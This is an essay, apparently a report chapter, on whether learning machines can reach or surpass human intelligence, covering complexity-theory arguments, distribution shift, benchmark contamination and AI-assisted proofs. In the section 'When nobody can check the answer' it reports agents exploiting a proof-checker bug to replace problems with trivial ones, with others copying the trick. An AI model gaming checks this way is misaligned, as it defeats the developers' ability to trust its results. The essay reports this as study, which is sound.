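Existing language models are also evidence against the stronger claim that today's systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar. If a situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next token, the predicted loss of 1.94 for DeepMind's Chinchilla means that the model would pick the writer's actual next token at least 14% of the time. Its vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so even if a hundred of them would be human-like in a given place, a token picked at random would be human-like only 0.3% of the time. Van Rooij and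 colleagues could correctly reply that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex without limit, but such a theorem doesn't predict failure at the level of complexity that people actually deal with.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that AGI can't be learned. He says a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" mathematically, because nobody can prove a theorem about the distribution of human behaviour without a precise description of it. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, because a blind search through all programs may be hopeless even when a network with suitable built-in preferences learns quickly.

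One possible way to repair the argument is to find human behaviour that does involve a cipher. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so their behaviour includes the outputs of algorithms that nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the written working, the task may become easy. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key that the person is using, no learner can succeed, but that failure isn't interesting, because another human couldn't predict the answers either and nobody would call her unintelligent for that.

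Even a repaired theorem would cover only some ways of building an intelligent machine. Dr Ingenia must imitate people using samples of what they do. A brain emulation would also use measurements of the brain, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without imitating them. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense also doesn't have to be human-like.

Van Rooij has sometimes stated the result more cautiously. A 2024 Neerlandistiek report on one of her talks gave the theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions are a form of inductive bias, and every practical learning system makes some. But in 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion without the qualification in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*), and wrote that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine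 learning. The article does not answer Guerzhoy's objection. Its preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably. The published version says "cannot realistically" and limits the claim to domain-general cognition, which is weaker but still more than the theorem supports. In Radboud University's press release about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij again says that AI systems can never be trained to human-level cognition.

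### Hard in the worst case

A problem is NP-hard because of its hardest cases, and its other cases may be easy. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every condition in a list true. 3-SAT, in which each condition has three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C", is NP-hard. Guerzhoy points out that the special case with only two alternatives per condition, 2-SAT, is tractable.

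The difference is that a choice in 2-SAT forces other choices. Take the conditions

(not A or B), (not B or C), (not A or not C)

If A is true, the first condition forces B to be true, the second then forces C to be true, and the third fails. So A must be false, which satisfies the first and third conditions, and making B false satisfies the second. Ruling out one alternative in a condition leaves only one, so the solver never has to choose between several. In 3-SAT, two alternatives remain, and the number of combinations to try can double with each such choice.

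Many 3-SAT problems are easy too. Each random condition rules out one-eighth of all the combinations, so with 100 variables and m conditions the average number of solutions is

2^100 × (7/8)^m

With 300 conditions, the expected number of solutions is about 5 trillion, and simple methods usually find one quickly. With 600, the expected number is about 0.00002, so there is almost certainly no solution. The hardest random problems lie in between, at about 4.3 conditions per variable. Problems from industry, such as checking a chip design, often have so much structure that programs solve examples with millions of variables.

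Protein folding is a similar case. Simplified mathematical versions of it are NP-hard, yet real proteins fold in microseconds to minutes, and DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most of them. The forum post *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that this is because evolution kept the proteins that fold reliably and so found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". It adds that finding such an island may still take an enormous amount of work, a caution that also applies to AI.

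Complexity theory does have practical consequences. A good cipher is hard to break for nearly every key, not just the worst ones, and people rely on this whenever they use online banking. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* infers that the theory has no practical consequences because its results mostly concern fully general solutions to a problem, but that is true of NP-hardness, not of good ciphers. As *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out, AI and other advances have brought most of the practical benefits that people expected from a proof that P = NP, while codes remain unbroken. To show that human-like intelligence is unlearnable, someone would have to show that learning it is more like breaking a cipher than like predicting how proteins fold.

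### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness also doesn't show how much time a problem takes. If P ≠ NP, the time needed for the hardest cases grows faster than any polynomial, but it could still grow much more slowly than an exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would rule this out for 3-SAT. It states that, for some number c greater than 1, every method takes at least about c^n steps on the hardest 3-SAT problems with n variables.

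The best known methods take roughly 1.307^n steps. If the hypothesis is false, there might be one that takes, for example, 2^√n:

| Variables | 1.307^n steps | 2^√n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10^11 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 10^116 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 10,000 | 10^1163 | 10^30 |

In a list of results from costly AI runs, Genewein and colleagues credit OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude with "candidate refutations" of this hypothesis. They do not claim that the hypothesis is false.

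A correct refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not undermine the Ingenia theorem, because the theorem rules out only polynomial-time methods and 2^√n is not a polynomial. A proof that P = NP would remove the theorem's basis, but refuting the hypothesis wouldn't prove that P = NP. The post on Computational Complexity says its author doesn't expect anyone, human or machine, to settle P versus NP in his lifetime.

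The claim that learning human-like behaviour must take an astronomical amount of time depends on something like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because NP-hardness alone doesn't support it. Refuting the hypothesis would therefore weaken the claim. Even if the hypothesis is true, the claim doesn't necessarily follow. For example, if a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables were converted into a learning problem with a situation described by a million bits, the time needed might be exponential in 100 but not in a million.

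A refutation would not make every rule learnable either. People can already factor large numbers, and so break RSA, in less than exponential time, but RSA stays secure because its users choose long enough keys. General learning would become easy only if something much stronger were true. If NP problems were easy on average, for instance, one efficient program could learn to predict any sequence that another efficient program generates. A refutation would also leave Guerzhoy's objection unaffected, since it concerns which distribution the theorem is about, not how long the hardest cases take.

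### Would the theorem apply to children?

Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers any method Dr Ingenia might use, not just machine learning. Children learn human-like behaviour partly from examples of what other people do, so if the result applied to the distribution of human behaviour, it would seem that no child could learn to talk.

Children probably inherit a preference for some rules over others. This is the obvious objection, but it supports Guerzhoy's point, because it means that a suitable inductive bias makes the problem tractable. A machine with an equally effective bias could learn too.

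Van Rooij and colleagues might then argue that finding such a bias is the intractable part. Evolution produced one, and Cotra estimated that this took a very large amount of computation, 10^41 FLOP. But the theorem doesn't show that engineers would need nearly as much, or that an AI system would need the same bias as a child.

There is also reason to expect much of human behaviour to be learnable, because each generation learns it from the one before. A grammar that children couldn't pick up from examples would disappear within a generation. The same applies to manners, crafts and school mathematics, although teachers can help with those by explaining. Culture therefore filters out most of what is too hard to learn, much as evolution filtered out proteins that don't fold. This argument is weaker for original discoveries. Nobody had to learn general relativity from examples before Einstein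 worked it out, so students' ability to learn it now is little evidence that a machine could have found it.

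## Whether learning from past data can serve in a changing world

Valiant's definition of learning requires good predictions only on new cases from the same source as the examples. Outside the laboratory, the source often changes, as slang, markets and diseases have over the past ten years. Researchers call any difference between a system's training data and the situations in which it is used "distribution shift". Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that such differences make artificial general intelligence impossible, not just difficult. The paper restates the argument of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and answers their critics.

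### The argument from complex systems

Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely a living body in its natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which loosely means that one stretch of their history is a poor guide to the rest.
3. So the situations that a trained model meets never follow the same distribution as its training data.
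4. Learning from data comes with a guarantee of good performance only if the distribution stays fixed.
5. So no trained model can have general intelligence.

A complex system, in their sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast such systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A clock can be very complicated without being complex in this sense.

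Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models, so if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour.

### A gamble that almost everyone loses

A process is ergodic if one long run of it has the same average as many separate runs at one moment. Rolling a die is ergodic because the average is about 3.5 whether one person rolls it 6,000 times or 6,000 people each roll it once.

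Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble that the physicist Ole Peters described in 2019. In each round a player tosses a coin, and her wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for heads or by 0.6 for tails. The average growth per round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5%. Suppose four players start with $100 and get the four possible results of two tosses. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, as expected, but three of the four have lost money. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so over a long run a player's wealth changes each round by a factor of about

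√0.9 ≈ 0.949

That is a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the average wealth is about $13,000, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. By then 86% of players have less than they started with, and after 1,000 rounds only about one player in 7,000 has made money. A few extremely lucky players account for all of the average gain.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but it is easy to learn because the distribution of the tosses never changes. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds will find that the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.6 and that they come up about equally often, and can then work out that the next player will probably lose.

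A learner can also fail on an ergodic process. If every year has the same four seasons, long weather records have the same average whatever month they start in. But a network trained only on January data will meet a different distribution in July. Distribution shift can therefore occur without non-ergodicity, and the third step of the argument doesn't follow from the second.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Their argument depends on the claim that these systems lack such recurrent patterns, and that claim is much too strong. A complex system can be unpredictable in some respects and very regular in others. Hearts beat regularly, people greet each other when they meet, and English speakers will still put most verbs after their subjects next year.

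### Where the guarantee comes from

Training makes a model's errors small on the examples it has. If the model is f, and the n examples are inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, then

training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

What a user cares about is the error on new cases:

true error = average of loss(f(x), y) over the distribution D

A model's error on its training examples will be close to its error in use if there are enough examples, the model's flexibility is suitably limited, and the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Under distribution shift, the training examples and the cases in use come from different distributions, so a small training error doesn't by itself guarantee a small error in use. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life always produces cases outside the training distribution.

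Suppose a network diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. It misdiagnoses 2% of patients with a common condition and 30% of those with a rare one. If 10% of the patients have the rare condition, its error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare condition, the error is 16%, although the network is the same.

The guarantee doesn't vanish as soon as the distributions differ, however. When each answer is simply right or wrong,

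error in use ≤ true error on D₀ + d(D₀, D₁)

Here d is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. For the clinic it is 0.4, so the error can't exceed 44.8%. If the only change were a new disease that affected 1% of patients, the error could rise by at most one percentage point. That might still be a disaster if the disease were deadly, but it would not make the network useless for other patients. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the shift is large where it matters, which is more than showing that there is always some shift.

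There are also guarantees that need no fixed distribution at all. Suppose a learner has a list of N forecasters, gives each a weight, and reduces the weights of those who do badly. With a suitable rule for the weights, after T predictions its average expected error exceeds that of the best forecaster on the list by at most

√(ln N ÷ 2T)

With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 predictions, this is 1.9 percentage points. The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that somebody chose in advance to fool the learner. It is limited because the best forecaster on the list may be poor and the learner has to find out the right answer after each prediction. But the result shows that the fourth step is true only of one standard kind of learning theory.

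### Simulating a brain and doing its work

Many critics reply to Landgrebe and Smith that brains are physical and that computers can simulate physical systems, usually citing the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists and agree that the mind is physical, but they object that the principle is a conjecture and that a simulation needs the system's equations and starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing about 10^26 interacting particles, along with the environment that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with, and nobody can measure all this. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, so it wouldn't predict an open environment.

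Critics are right that nobody will simulate a brain particle by particle. People who work on brain emulation hope that a description of neurons and synapses will be enough, but whether it will be is an open question. The unpredictability of an open environment is a weak objection, because a chemist can't predict one either, and a working copy of her brain wouldn't need to.

As with Turing's Wager, a machine that learns doesn't need the brain's program. Chess programs beat world champions without a model of any champion's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chess has fixed rules. Their preferred example is conversation, and in a 2021 paper they argued that AI models can't emulate the new contexts and shifting intentions that arise in it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a machine for five minutes and then say which was human. Participants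 chose the language model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine needs a mathematical model of a speaker's brain to hold a conversation, though a five-minute test doesn't show that a model could follow someone's intentions through a month of negotiations.

### People learn from a changing past too

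Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they think human brains have it. But every adult brain has had a great deal of preparation, from evolution and childhood. The link between training error and true error holds for any learner that generalises from past cases, whether machine or brain. So if distribution shift ruled out general intelligence in everything that learns from experience, it would rule it out in people too.

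They could say that brains do something besides learning from the past. As materialists, they would then have to explain which physical process does this and why no machine could use it. Their answer is that nobody can capture the process in mathematics. But evolution produced it without any mathematics, and engineers regularly train networks whose workings they can't describe beforehand. A lack of equations therefore doesn't prevent training from finding the process, though this doesn't show that training will find it.

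People also make mistakes when conditions change. A British visitor to Paris may look the wrong way before crossing the road, then learn to look left first. A machine can also adapt during use, through in-context learning, written notes or the newer methods of continual learning. When a software agent meets an unfamiliar error message, it can read the documentation and try something else, even if its training didn't cover that exact error. Genewein and colleagues also expect developers to train systems on data from the systems' own actions, in simulation and in the real world. This would widen the range of situations covered in training and include the results of the systems' mistakes.

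These replies mean that researchers have to measure the limits of learned systems, because the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't determine them. The replies don't show that current systems can cope with whatever the future brings.

### Material absent from training

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

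Taken literally, this is already false. At the loss of 1.94 per token that the scaling law predicted for Chinchilla, a typical passage of 50 tokens has a probability of about

e^(−1.94 × 50) ≈ 10^−42

Even a training set of 33 trillion tokens contains only about 3 × 10^13 such passages. Apart from quotations and stock phrases, nearly every passage of that length that people type into a chatbot is absent from its training data, and chatbots handle most of them well.

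A more reasonable version of the claim would be that machines fail on new *kinds* of problem. As evidence, Landgrebe and Smith cite Apple's experiments with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle, so models that struggled with long versions of it weren't failing on a new kind of problem.

### Why ordinary test scores don't settle it

Developers usually support claims about ability with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of these scores are worthless as evidence of general intelligence because the test problems or their answers were in the training data, a problem called contamination.

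Their main example is SWE-bench, which has 2,294 real software problems from GitHub. A model has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. Leading models were scoring nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

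These faults have opposite effects, since remembering a solution raises a model's score and a test that rejects correct work lowers it. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, which is a lot when companies compete over a few points. The audit therefore shows that the scores were unreliable, but not how good the models were. On SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark designed to limit contamination, leading models scored about 23% at its release, when comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination can't explain the whole gap.

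Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers to each question and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, probably because they had seen the test, since understanding a question gives little idea of which wrong answers the examiner wrote. A 2026 review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method detects such contamination reliably in all conditions.

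Scores can mislead even without contamination. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers and those with impressive-looking citations. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

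Landgrebe and Smith say that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible. Better evidence has to come from problems whose answers the systems can't have seen.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions. It has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for its verified scores, and people can solve all of them. Its reports give these results:

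| System | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | September | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes each screen to the model, returns the model's moves to the test and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still read. The standard harness is the same for every developer's model, so 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing Astra with the others. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed for managing long inputs. The two results came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference does not show progress over time.

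Someone who wants to know what a whole system can do might still prefer the higher figure. That is fair if the features behind it also help with other long tasks, but if they help only with games like these, the score is weak evidence of general intelligence. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence against the prediction, though not conclusive. Once the format was public, developers could train their models on similar games, so the scored games may have been new to Astra without being a new kind of problem. A harder test would measure the models on a different format before developers could train them on it.

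### New mathematics

Mathematics offers problems that are new in a stronger sense, because nobody has solved them. The problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark are at research level, but most have answers that their authors already know and keep private. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* These scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected errors in between that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

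The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had only found solutions that other people had already published. Finding them was useful, but crediting GPT-5 with solving the problems was the same mistake as reading a contaminated score as a sign of ability. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another of the problems, number 728, more or less autonomously. Nobody knew of an earlier solution, though there were similar results with similar proofs.

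The claims since then have been much larger. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But a proof in Lean isn't always a discovery. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, translating mathematics that people had completed in the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to do the same, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

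The Riemann hypothesis is different, because nobody had proved it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a formula called the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. In August 2026 a research version of Claude found an argument that more than 67.25% of these zeros lie on the line, according to *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he believed was a proof for all of them, written in 17 million lines of Lean. He had directed Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond the mathematics he had mastered.

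A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after confirming that it proves the actual Riemann hypothesis, not an easier statement that resembles it, and running it through several independent checkers (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Using several checkers was sensible because in September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown that a bug in Lean let a bogus proof pass. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had also verified the proof on his own computer (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). Another team compressed it to about 76,000 lines and said it was correct, according to Datta's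 *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026).

As of early December 2026, little doubt remains that the proof is correct, but mathematicians have not yet absorbed it. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

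Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said "I don't think any human was about to find this" in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Claude had certainly read a lot of related mathematics, as any number theorist has, but its training data is very unlikely to have contained the proof. This is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction.

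Other results support the same conclusion. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* describes as Lean-verified. Mathematicians outside the company have since formalised several of the other results, and some have extended them. For example, *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) reports that they extended OpenAI's bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication to more number systems.

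It isn't always clear how much of a result is new. In September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Hours earlier, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had released AI-assisted results on related equations. They built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, some of which were in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied this and said his prompts could not have influenced its system, even through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. This is again a question of contamination, which a proof checker can't answer because it checks only whether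 a proof is valid.

Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed in November to have proved that a breakdown can occur without any outside force. They had not yet released a data file needed for a key step, so nobody could fully check the proof.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is the wrong test of their argument because its rules don't change. This is a fair defence of their claim about open environments, but they would have to give up their broader prediction about material absent from training. The reply also limits what the proofs show about general intelligence, since a machine could be better at mathematics than any human and still be bad at running a hospital.

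### Work without an answer key

Software is closer to the changing world than pure mathematics is. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux through which an ordinary user could gain greater control of a computer. The system also confirmed the flaws and drafted repairs. Its training data surely included many similar flaws, but it could not have memorized these ones unless somebody had already published them.

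Landgrebe and Smith argue that model-written code has high error rates and has caused outages, including some at Amazon in March 2026, because language models don't account for how a piece of code fits into the larger system. They grant that the models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. But people's code also causes outages, so a few examples don't show that model-written code is worse.

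Open-ended research has no test suite or proof checker to show whether the work is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

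Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges may have favoured their own way of answering the questions. But they also knew the questions best, and they rejected both results. The agents could evidently do the technical work, but they did not produce research that these experts would accept.

This failure fits Landgrebe and Smith's view better than any result in mathematics does, but it may have a simpler explanation. Developers can train a model on millions of programs and proofs that a computer marks automatically, while expert judgements of whole research projects are slow and expensive to collect. If that is the cause, agents should do better as developers give them more feedback on research, whereas if Landgrebe and Smith are right, later models should keep failing on new projects however much feedback they get.

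## Whether learning machines can go beyond the human level

A machine that learned to do everything people do would reach the human level but might go no further. The claim that it could go further needs separate support, particularly for systems that learn mostly from what people have written.

### The imitation ceiling

The usual objection goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train language models to predict what people write.
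2. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do.
3. People's writing shows only human ability.

Therefore, a language model can at best equal humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A chemist who reports that a reaction yielded 37% only had to weigh the product, but a model that could predict the number would have to understand the reaction better than the chemist did. The goal of predicting human text therefore doesn't limit a model to human ability. But real models' predictions are far from perfect, so this doesn't show that any of them will surpass the people they learn from.

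The objection is correct in one simple setting. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that learns from several experts, each equally likely to supply any example. Such a model predicts best when it reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour. Its average score is then the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

The model can escape this limit by choosing likely answers more often than the experts do. Suppose that in a certain chess position, players find the best move half the time, and otherwise make one of five blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also finds the best move half the time. But its users can lower a setting called the temperature, τ, which changes the probabilities:

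new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/τ)

At τ = 0.5, the best move has a weight of 0.25 and the five blunders together have 0.05, so the model picks the best move 83% of the time. At τ = 0.25, it picks the best move 99% of the time. In effect, lowering τ takes a majority vote among the players.

Zhang's team tested this with transformers that learned from lists of moves in online games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% against them. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since a vote removes only the mistakes that players don't share. An ordinary amateur is rated about 1,500, so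 this method alone is unlikely to produce a superhuman player.

### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about an invented world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made different mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

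People often share misconceptions, and a majority vote among them would preserve those errors. A model trained on their writing can still do better than any one person if people who understand a subject write about it more than others do. Most writing about tax law comes from people who know some tax law, so a model that imitates typical writing on each subject can be competent in more fields than any one of the people it learned from.

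A model might also combine facts that no single author had put together. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, a model that has learned both facts could infer the author's birthplace. Such combinations can lead to discoveries. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected them and suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea for some patients. A model trained on papers from every field has far more such pairs to work with than any scientist, though it still has to identify which ones matter.

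### Learning from results

The imitation ceiling doesn't apply at all to a system that learns from results instead of people. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with random play and the rules of the game. Its network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates the final result. A search then follows the most promising moves several steps ahead, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first guess. After each game against itself, training reduces

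(result − estimate)² − Σ (search's probability for a move × ln of the network's probability)

The first part makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second brings its initial guesses closer to the results of the search. A better network then makes the next search better, so the program can keep improving without a stronger player to copy.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 and drew the rest. It considered 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was evidently much better at choosing which moves to examine. It also discovered the twelve most popular human openings for itself. Critics objected to the settings the team had chosen for Stockfish, but in a longer match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and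 lost 6 of 1,000 games.

Developers now train language models on mathematics and software in a related way. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and each attempt receives

advantage = (its score − the group's average) ÷ the spread of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model then learns nothing from the problem, although the problems it can't yet solve are the ones it most needs to learn from.

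Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions, though only rarely. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise that success rate from 1% to 50% without making any new problem solvable.

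*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model's score by changing only a few of its tokens. Training raised a small model's score on competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised the original model's score to 18.4%. Making the original model begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

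In Cai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training slightly reduced the share of problems that models could solve within 256 attempts. When the training also included worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability, that share rose to 9.8 percentage points above the original models' share. But a teacher supplied those solutions, so the result doesn't show that a model can surpass its teachers.

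*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at simple steps. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million billion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 8% of the time. The original model could produce the proof in principle, but the chance was too small to matter in practice. The sceptics' limit also depends on what the original model might write, not on what people can do, and the recent proofs of open problems suggest that this limit is above the human level in mathematics.

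### When nobody can check the answer

AlphaZero's games could be scored perfectly because the rules determine who has won. No program can determine whether a peace treaty will last or whether a novel is good. Human judges can partly substitute for such a program, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Training on their preferences might therefore take a machine somewhat beyond the judges' own ability. But once the judges can no longer tell which answer is better, training can only teach the machine to produce answers that impress them.

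Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that progress toward superintelligence is limited more by a lack of verified information about the world than by a lack of computation. A computer can generate unlimited text, but checking whether it is true requires evidence from outside the text. They recommend training agents in commercial supply networks, where it is possible to check outcomes such as whether a payment cleared. This proposal is less convincing than their account of the problem, because commercial transactions reveal little about medicine or politics. Ding and Wang also work for Alibaba, which runs such networks, so they may have a commercial interest in the proposal.

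Even an automatic check can fail if a learner finds a fault in it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected and organised a boycott. As learners get better at finding faults, their developers will need better checks, or the training will reward cheating.

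### The advantages of being digital

In his 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton distinguished ordinary computation from what he called "mortal" computation. If a digital computer breaks, another can load the same weights and behave in exactly the same way. A mortal computer would be an analogue device that learned to use the peculiarities of its own parts, as a brain does. Its weights would be useless in any other device, so what it had learned would be lost when it broke. But it could use much less power, because its parts wouldn't have to behave identically.

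Brains have to pass on knowledge less directly, such as by talking. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second across a wide range of languages. The 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at four bits each, contain 6.4 trillion bits. Sending that much by speech would take about 5,200 years.

Copies of a model can also learn together. If 1,000 copies each work through 100 different cases, a program can average the changes that each would make to its weights and apply the result to all of them. Every copy then learns from 100,000 cases. This works only because the copies are identical, so a change that helps one has the same effect in the others. People can't combine their learning this way because the neurons in one brain don't correspond to those in another.

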